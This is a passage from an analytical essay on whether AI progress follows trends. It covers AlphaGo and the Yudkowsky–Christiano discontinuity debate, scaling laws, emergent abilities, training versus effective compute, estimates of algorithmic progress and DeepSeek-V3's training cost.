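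Extra computing power doesn't improve every program equally, either. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes Facebook researchers' open copy of one of AlphaGo's successors, reports a gain of about 200 Elo points each time the amount of search doubles, which would be more than 600 points for a tenfold increase. AlphaGo itself gained fewer than 300 points when it went from 8 GPUs to 280, a 35-fold increase. The ratings come from different scales and opponents, but no single conversion from computing power to Elo points fits both programs.

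### Yudkowsky and Christiano

The best-known argument about AlphaGo is between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano thinks that before any AI can transform the world, a slightly worse one will already have changed it a great deal. Yudkowsky thinks AI could go from having little effect to being unstoppable with few useful steps in between, and he uses AlphaGo as one of his main examples.

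On the day DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He thought it refuted the idea that progress always follows a smooth exponential curve, whatever new algorithms people invent. The two men argued about this at length in September 2021.

Christiano disputed that there was a ten-year break in the trend. DeepMind had found people who expected to wait a decade, but he didn't think one expert's bad forecast should count for much. On his reading of the data, Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. They had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012, and the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui almost four years later was 4 or 5 stones stronger. He attributed one of those stones to extra hardware. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger than that version, so overtaking them took only a small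 jump.

Yudkowsky distrusted handicap stones as a measure of progress in Go. He asked what the history of chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps, and worried that someone had searched for a measure that made AlphaGo look predictable in hindsight. He considered going from 5 dan amateur to top professional in four years an enormous leap. Christiano answered that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that a stone corresponds to a roughly constant number of Elo points.

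The conversion used by computer-go.info supports Christiano on this point. It counts a professional 9 dan like Lee Sedol as an amateur 9 dan, so programs gained four stones in the four years from 2012 to 2016, the same rate as before. But one of the site's listed assumptions is that a stone means the same at every level, which Yudkowsky doubted.

Yudkowsky did better on what happened after the Lee Sedol match. DeepMind kept improving the program, and by the end of 2017 its successors were far beyond any human. Christiano first estimated that they were about five or six years ahead of trend, then recalculated when Yudkowsky pressed him to use Elo. The new programs were about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012, and the earlier rate had been about 200 points a year, so they had made 16 years of progress in 5, which put them 11 years ahead. He took off at least 2 years for the hardware they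 used to play, and a bit more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate the differences. After thinking it over, he settled on about 10 years, which would just reach AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity.

So Christiano looks right about the milestone and Yudkowsky about the size of the jump. Programs first beat the best human roughly on schedule, and the headlines were about that, but later programs won by a margin that nobody had predicted from a trend line.

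They also disagreed about what AlphaGo implies for AI in general. Christiano attributed the jump to how little people had invested in Go. In a small field, one serious effort can overtake everything before it. Progress tends to be smoother in large industries, because many companies have already spent heavily on every improvement they can find. He expects powerful AI to come from an industry like that. His explanation fits the history of computer Go well, since Facebook had one or two people on its program and DeepMind had 15 to 20.

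Yudkowsky replied that smooth investment doesn't guarantee smooth results. He argued that AlphaGo added only a little new technology to earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go. He also objected to changing the axis until the jump goes away, saying that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways." Even nuclear weapons, he argued, could look like part of a smooth trend on the right graph, such as one showing destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry.

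That objection is fair, since explaining the jump doesn't change the fact that it happened. But Christiano was asking whether a similar jump is likely to happen again, and the cause affects how likely that is. If the jump happened because one rich company entered a neglected field, another is less likely in a field where rich companies already compete.

AlphaGo alone can't settle this, since both men explained it after the fact. Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't have predicted it. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept treating AlphaGo as evidence for his view without offering predictions that could be proved wrong.

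### When the budget is the surprise

The comparisons so far count only the hardware used for playing. Judged by that hardware, the later programs look even more surprising than they do by date. According to DeepMind's later figures, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol ran on 48 TPUs (chips that Google designed for neural networks). AlphaGo Master, which beat the world's top-ranked player in May 2017, ran on 4. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, also ran on 4 and beat Master in 89 games out of 100. Zero's rating was 5,185, more than 1,400 points above that of the version that beat Lee, with a twelfth as many chips.

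Much of the computing had moved to training, which a chart of progress against the hardware used for play leaves out. DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero, a more general successor that also learned chess, used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 years of work for a single TPU. Facebook's copy needed 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks.

AlphaGo Zero is less puzzling when plotted against training compute, because it used an enormous amount. Facebook reached a similar level with its own enormous training run, which suggests that once the method was public, another company mostly needed enough compute. But the method had to come first, because the programs of 2012 had only small, simple models to train, and as much compute as Zero used would have done little for them.

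But the amount of compute was also surprising, because researchers at Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero didn't fit the trend in training compute for their date. Including them didn't change the central estimate of compute growth for large models, but it made the data much noisier. Among record-setting models alone, excluding them gave a much better fit and drastically changed the upper end of the estimated growth rate. One of the researchers leaned towards treating both as off-trend.

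Calling AlphaGo Zero normal for its compute therefore explains one anomaly, the program's performance, with another, the size of its training run. Before 2017, the usual growth in training compute would have given no reason to expect a run that large, least of all for a board game.

Still, forecasting a surprising budget is different from forecasting a surprising algorithm. In 2014 nobody knew the design of AlphaGo Zero, but everyone knew that Google was rich and that little money was being spent on computer Go. Brundage reports that at a gathering of game AI experts about a year before AlphaGo, people generally agreed that Go programs would improve faster if Google or a similar company made a concerted effort. They couldn't tell from any trend line whether Google would make that effort.

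## Training compute as the axis

Scaling laws are the main reason to plot language models against training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found simple formulas that link a model's compute to its performance. These formulas made it possible to estimate how much a language model would improve with more compute. In 2014, nobody could have said how much stronger a Go program would get with a hundred times more training compute.

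### What the scaling laws measured

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A model that correctly predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

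Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell along a power law:

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The formula assumes the developer divides the compute well between a bigger model and more text. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point. At 1 petaflop/s-day the formula gives a loss of 2.66, so the model typically assigns the right token a probability of 7%. GPT-3 used about 3,500 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.77 and a typical probability of 17%.

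These gains were small for so much compute, but very regular. The law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and most other choices hardly mattered. For example, Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a model's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 only slightly affected its loss. So among models of the same general design, compute alone largely predicted loss.

### GPT-3 by date and by compute

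GPT-3 was the first big test of the idea. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model, which had 175 billion parameters. The largest earlier model of its kind had 17 billion, and GPT-2, from the year before, had 1.5 billion. GPT-3 could do many new tasks from a few dozen examples in its prompt, with no further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls this "surprising behavior" and notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked it.

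GPT-3 scored 86.4% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. The previous record was 68.0%. Not long before, other researchers had seen doubling a model's size raise the score by only 1.5%. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Anyone who projected recent scores forward by date would probably have agreed.

GPT-3 looks much less strange when judged by compute. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of nearly the same design, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss kept falling along the power law, with only small deviations, for two orders of magnitude of compute beyond the range Kaplan and colleagues had covered.

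Judged by date, GPT-3 was surprising because of the size of its training run. A comparison in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, implies that GPT-2 used around 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much, little more than a year later. At fivefold growth a year, that increase would have taken three and a half years. According to the formula, 300 times as much compute lowers the loss by about a quarter.

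The power law was only four months old when GPT-3 came out, and few people expected it to continue. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* argues that GPT-3 was important because it showed the trend continuing, which shocked people who had dismissed the idea of simply making models bigger. The commenter adds that a trend can stop at any time and that it's easy to draw one in hindsight.

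The formula also predicted only GPT-3's loss, not that a model with a loss of about 1.77 would be able to add three-digit numbers. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a meeting where researchers still found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data.

### Same compute, better model

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that developers had been using compute inefficiently. Size and text should grow equally, so by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much a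 model changes at each step and which developers usually lower during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of length, and this made training on less text look less effective than it could be.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with a different formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text with certainty. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed that data and disputed how precisely Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the constants.

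"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its advice to train smaller models on more text by comparing a new model, Chinchilla, with DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher.

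Gopher and Chinchilla used the same amount of training compute, so compute can't explain any of the performance gap between them. On a chart of performance against compute, Chinchilla would sit above a line through GPT-3 and Gopher, even though its developers only split the same compute budget differently between model size and training data. A scaling law therefore describes how performance changes with compute under a particular training recipe, and researchers can improve the recipe.

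### Abilities that appear abruptly

People use models for particular tasks rather than for their loss, and performance on some tasks also jumps when plotted against compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it.

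"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results from a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply at 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold differed between developers.

Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing when given a single example. Brown and colleagues suspected that its architecture was the problem and suggested training a different kind of model. But Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the same basic architecture, so a different kind of model wasn't necessary.

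Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness could come from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer has five digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵. For four models with p at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the scores are 0.2%, 3%, 17% and 59%. Accuracy on each digit rises in even steps, but the score barely moves at first and then rises steeply. On a test with 100 questions, the weakest model would most likely score zero.

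Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3 models to test whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in some image models, where nobody had reported such jumps, by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

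Jason Wei, who led the original paper, was not convinced. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a nearly right answer. He agrees that a smoother score would be very valuable if it could predict when exact answers will arrive, but he hadn't seen good evidence that it could. His paper had shown loss improving on six tasks while the scores stayed flat, and this didn't help him predict where the scores would rise sharply. He also gives cases where changing the score doesn't remove the jump. On one task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a sharp kink.

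Both sides have a point, because they answer different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues explain why many of the jumps happen, and their arithmetic is hard to dispute. But a forecaster in 2020 who had only scores of zero on a strict test couldn't have predicted the jump from them, whatever its cause.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

One response has been to change the horizontal axis again, this time to loss. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a proposal by Du and colleagues to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This deals with cases like Gopher and Chinchilla, because models with the same loss tend to perform alike even if they differ in size and amount of training text.

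However, loss does not reliably predict performance on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, some scores jumped suddenly, some were noisy, some showed no trend, and some got worse as models improved. The result also depended on the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, although both studies included models trained on the same text. One difference between the studies was the number of answer choices.

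*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) cites two studies that could predict the average score over many benchmarks from compute, while scores on single tasks were noisy. This is a reason to trust a combined index like the ECI more than any one benchmark when judging whether a model is on trend.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that researchers can foresee a jump on a single benchmark. It uses Delphi, a family of models trained with the same recipe on 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, these models score near zero until 10²² FLOP, and the largest scores 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to models up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 percentage points too low for the largest model. Adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error only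 to 12 points.

Van Adrichem and colleagues solved this by giving the models help. In one version, the prompt contains the worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words visible, models with as little as 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%, so there was something to measure. More help had much the same effect as more compute, at a roughly constant exchange rate, so the researchers could fit one equation to both and set the help to zero to predict a larger model's score. In the version that was most accurate on Delphi, a stronger model influences each word of the answer. Using only models up to 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, this version predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points.

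This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, since the small models evidently already had some of the skill. It also provides the kind of prediction that Wei said was missing. But the models already existed, so these were not forecasts of unknown results, and the method needs a family of models trained with the same recipe. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that scoring can create false jumps but still claims to find real ones inside small models during training.

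### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Earlier generations of GPT each used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the last. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released that February. Transformer calculates that if GPT-5 had followed the earlier pattern, it would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

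GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 and set a record on the ECI. GPT-4.5 never did, which is striking for such a large model because a record on that index is not a very high bar. The lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

GPT-5 looks normal when progress is judged by date. Wildeford found in *GPT-5* that the model's METR time horizon was very much in line with the earlier trend, as was its progress on FrontierMath. It is an anomaly only when plotted against training compute, because it outperformed a model trained with more compute.

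According to Epoch AI, this happened because OpenAI changed what it spent compute on. Most developers used to spend about 100 times more on pre-training than on post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. From around September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning models produced much larger gains for the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that developers using them could match the old performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

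Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 and get an even better model. Post-training a model that large would have needed more high-quality training data and many more experiments, which would have been slower and more expensive than on a smaller model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding, and people had been waiting for GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

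All this is inference from outside the company. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data and says it varies by benchmark. The comparison covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably used more compute in total when experiments are counted.

GPT-4.5 is less disappointing than it looks. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes a discussion in which OpenAI's chief system architect described the project as aiming for another tenfold jump in compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how much improvement to expect from a tenfold jump over GPT-4. Meta released the Llama models within eight months of 2024, so they probably differ little in their methods. By tmychow's estimate, GPT-4.5 was on trend or slightly above it.

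Both views can be right, because a tenfold increase in compute goes with about 9 ECI points within one training recipe but 20 along the frontier. If GPT-4.5 gained the 9 points expected from its extra compute, it would still be 11 points below the frontier line. It was mostly a big model with an older recipe, though the chart made it look like a failure of scaling.

### When training compute is a good judge

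Training compute works best as the axis for models that are trained the same way but differ in size, such as the eight GPT-3 models or the Delphi family. Within such a family, a point far off the trend line is informative because it has few possible explanations. It may mean that a training run went wrong, or that a benchmark has started to reward a skill the smaller models didn't have. Developers can also use the line to predict performance before they commit to an expensive run. Wei notes that GPT-4's loss on some evaluations could be predicted from models with less than a thousandth of its compute.

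Training compute works badly as an axis for comparing the leading companies' models. According to Epoch AI, most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. If they had followed the fivefold yearly growth of the largest training runs, they would have reached more than 50 times GPT-4's compute. Some models used much more than three times, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, but they didn't clearly beat their best rivals. A chart of record scores against raw compute would show a large improvement with almost no extra compute, but it wouldn't show whether the improvement came from better data, better post-training or a better design.

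Even with full disclosure, it isn't obvious which compute to count. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a small one, and Epoch AI asks whether the small model's total should then include the compute that went into the large one. The small model may look ordinary for its compute if the total includes it, but may look like a breakthrough otherwise.

Developers rarely disclose training compute. Ten times GPT-4's compute would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* says GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much compute as each of two smaller models, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. That implies 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-4.5's expected score on the frontier line differs by 4 to 10 points depending on which estimate is used. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra came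 out in September 2026, but outsiders still can't tell whether that prediction was right because OpenAI hasn't released the figures.

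## Effective compute: counting better algorithms as well

Chinchilla and GPT-5 look too good for their training compute because that measure leaves out better methods, which effective compute includes. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, from August 2025, compares an earlier, weaker model with a later, stronger one and defines effective compute by how many times more compute a team would have needed to match the later model "using algorithms available at the time when the earlier model was developed". METR assumes this hypothetical team has about three months to adapt the old methods to the larger scale.

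Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP and, a year later, a better one with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using newer methods that need a third of the compute for the same result. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 3 × 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.5 × 10²⁶. That is 15 times the compute of the first model, so effective compute rose 15-fold while raw compute rose fivefold.

Chinchilla, for example, used the same raw compute as Gopher but balanced model size and text better. In their 2024 paper on algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues calculated that this better balance cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4 at the scale of the largest models of the time, so Chinchilla's effective compute was perhaps 2 to 4 times higher than Gopher's. On a chart of effective compute, Chinchilla moves to the right by that factor, and some or all of its surprising lead disappears.

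The definition requires a way to tell when two models perform equally well, which METR calls a key challenge. Earlier researchers often compared how well models predict text, but that misses much of what reasoning models gained from post-training. METR instead imagines a panel of experts judging each model's economic value.

### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

To put a new model on this axis, an analyst needs to know how much more efficient its methods are. Most estimates are yearly rates, ranging from about 3 times to about 60 times a year.

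The lowest comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. They used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well each predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection. They then took the Chinchilla formula for loss and added the date:

loss = A/N^α × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + B/D^β × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The constants a and b describe how quickly each part of the loss shrinks over time for a fixed model size and amount of text. The fit implies that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. "Progress" here means better pre-training, including better text, because the formula doesn't separate better data from better use of the same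 data.

The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, who led the work, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. Whitfill's criticism implies that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

The paper behind the ECI has a higher estimate. There, Ho and colleagues used an equation without the date:

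capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The estimate of k comes from the twelve LLaMA models. The part of a model's capability that its compute doesn't explain, b, was then calculated for each frontier model, and it rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, that is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the three generations of LLaMA, taken separately, give factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. These figures include some gains from post-training and exclude distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model.

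Epoch AI also lists a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on Artificial Analysis's index. For each score level, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. The training compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and almost 60-fold a year on his weighted average.

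Scher was measuring catch-up, or how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Latecomers have advantages that leaders lack, including distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities and needed only 3% of its training compute. But distillation doesn't let a developer go beyond the original, so catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier.

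| Estimate | Data | Method | What "progress" means | Fall in compute needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law that includes the date | Better pre-training, including data | About 3× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models, with k from 12 LLaMA models | Capability that compute doesn't explain | Mostly pre-training, without distillation | About 6× (1–50×) |
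| Scher, 2025 | Models from 2023–2025 | Lines through the cheapest models at each score | Catch-up, including distillation | 16–60× |

Scher's method is simple, but each line goes through only a few models, and one line falls 30,000-fold a year. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year.

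The choice of performance level can matter as much as the method. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates how quickly the compute needed for image recognition fell. At 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months, or about threefold a year. At 88%, close to the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He adds that his estimate could easily change.

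### Better data and bigger models

Even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how the models are built. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, are almost six years apart. At that rate, the later model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 has many improvements, but its design isn't different enough from GPT-2's to make a factor of a million easy to believe.

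*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues that most of the measured gains came from better training text rather than cleverer algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes a small-scale experiment that supports this claim. Models were trained on different combinations of recipe and text, drawn from one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year between 2019 and 2025. Training used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the models were tested on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient.

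The gains partly overlapped, so changing both together improved efficiency by only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44 times given by multiplying 12 by 3.7. The balance between data and recipes may also differ at the frontier. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful filtering may help them more. Beren himself thinks algorithms have recently begun to matter more again, particularly for reinforcement learning.

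Gundlach and colleagues found that a better method can save more compute in larger training runs, as transformers did when compared with the older LSTMs. They also tested newer features of the transformer, such as how it encodes the position of words. Most of these saved less than half the compute, and the savings hardly changed with scale.

Only two changes seemed to become much more valuable with scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text. Extrapolated to typical training runs of 2023, the switch was worth a factor of 352 in effective compute and the better balance a factor of 3.7. The other innovations counted were worth a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same innovations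 together might be worth only a factor of 20.

The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and Epoch AI calls it heroic to extrapolate from them over another five orders of magnitude. But if the result is even roughly right, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress is really growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, gives a hypothetical example in which developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold with size, the usual methods would record tenfold algorithmic progress over that period, even though the algorithms hadn't changed.

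A model's effective compute also depends on which older method the analyst compares it with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only part of the model for each token. These models' efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those.

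Scale can't fully explain AI progress either, because models such as GPT-5 have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of effective compute because it seemed far too cheap for its performance. It came close to the best American models on some important tasks and cost much less to train. In January 2025, its developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, followed it with R1, a reasoning model, and investors panicked. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies to ever* reports that Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value in one day. People were saying that a small Chinese company had spent only millions of dollars to match billion-dollar American models.

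Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an essay, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs. He wrote that the cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, or about as good as they would have been with half the compute. He multiplied 4 by 2 and concluded that a cost 8 times lower would be "totally normal".

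The blogger Simon Willison highlighted the essay's figure for the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means $20 million to $40 million, Amodei's curve predicts that a model like V3 would cost an eighth as much, or $2.5 million to $5 million.

By date, V3 was behind. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes Amodei as saying that it came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. V3 was astonishing for the cost of its training run, but ordinary once better methods are taken into account. The training run was only part of DeepSeek's spending. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei argued that the company's total spending wasn't so different from that of American AI developers.

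*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the fourfold rate and suggests that Amodei may have counted some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical speed. When it buys more chips, the larger system is harder to coordinate, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%, making the system 1.5 times faster. The company now has more chips running at the same efficiency as at the start, so its growth in compute already includes the engineers' gain. Multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the gain twice.

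This is a good objection to using Amodei's rate to calculate effective compute, especially since he said the rate included cheaper hardware. It's a weaker objection to what he said about V3, because he was comparing costs, and cheaper hardware does reduce costs. The post's author also admits to having no experience training language models, whereas Amodei has a great deal.

Other readers thought Amodei had left out the most impressive part. A commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* asks whether he deliberately played down R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason without imitating human examples. The criticism may be fair, but it concerns a different model.

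The bigger problem is that Amodei's test was very easy to pass. His fourfold rate and his factor of 2 for V3's quality were both guesses. If algorithmic progress could be anywhere in Ho's range of 2 to 50 times a year, a model a year later and half as far along the curve could cost from 4 to 100 times less and still be on trend. Amodei also runs a competitor and used the essay to argue for controls on chip exports to China, so he wasn't a neutral judge of V3's quality.

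Still, he was probably right that V3 should be expected to cost much less than older models. Even at 1.57 times a year, the low rate from the small retraining experiments, a year's progress and a factor of 2 for quality would make it about 3 times cheaper. At 3 times a year, it would be 6 times cheaper. People who compared V3's cost directly with that of older models were treating this expected drop as a surprise.

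### Is every model on trend by construction?

Effective compute can also make any anomaly disappear, however large. If an analyst converts b in the ECI equation into an efficiency factor of e^(b/k) and multiplies the model's compute by it, then:

k × ln(effective compute) = k × ln(training compute) + b = capability

Every model is now exactly on the line because the analyst calculated each model's horizontal position from its score.

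Suppose each tenfold increase in compute is worth 12 points, and a new model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP scores 12 points higher than the old methods would have with the same compute. The analyst concludes that the new methods are 10 times more efficient and plots the model at 10²⁷, on the line. If it had scored 60 points higher, the analyst would have concluded that the methods were 100,000 times more efficient and plotted it at 10³¹, also on the line. Any score would put the model on the line, because the analyst calculates its effective compute from its score.

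METR also defines effective compute as the amount of compute the old methods would need to match the new model. This definition can express the size of an advance, as in "this improvement was worth four times the compute", but it can't show that the advance was normal.

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency separately, by training old and new methods with equal compute and using the difference in results to work out how much compute the new method saves. They can then multiply a frontier model's raw compute by that factor and predict its score from earlier models. Because this prediction doesn't use the frontier model's own score, the actual score can be higher or lower than predicted.

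Ho and colleagues recount that researchers re-created image recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had since fallen 44-fold. More recently, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reported that a small modern model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The post attributes about a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves a factor of about 100 for everything else, or a bit less than a factor of 2 a year.

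Independent measurements can disagree with the trend. The small retraining experiments found a gain of about 15 times over six years, while a trend of 3 times a year would give 729 times. If the experiments were right, frontier models would have improved far more than their methods and compute can explain. It's more likely that the experiments missed a lot of the progress than that all these models are anomalies. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* says the same. The experiments didn't cover synthetic data, very long texts or reinforcement learning, and the models were too small to benefit from improvements that only matter at scale.

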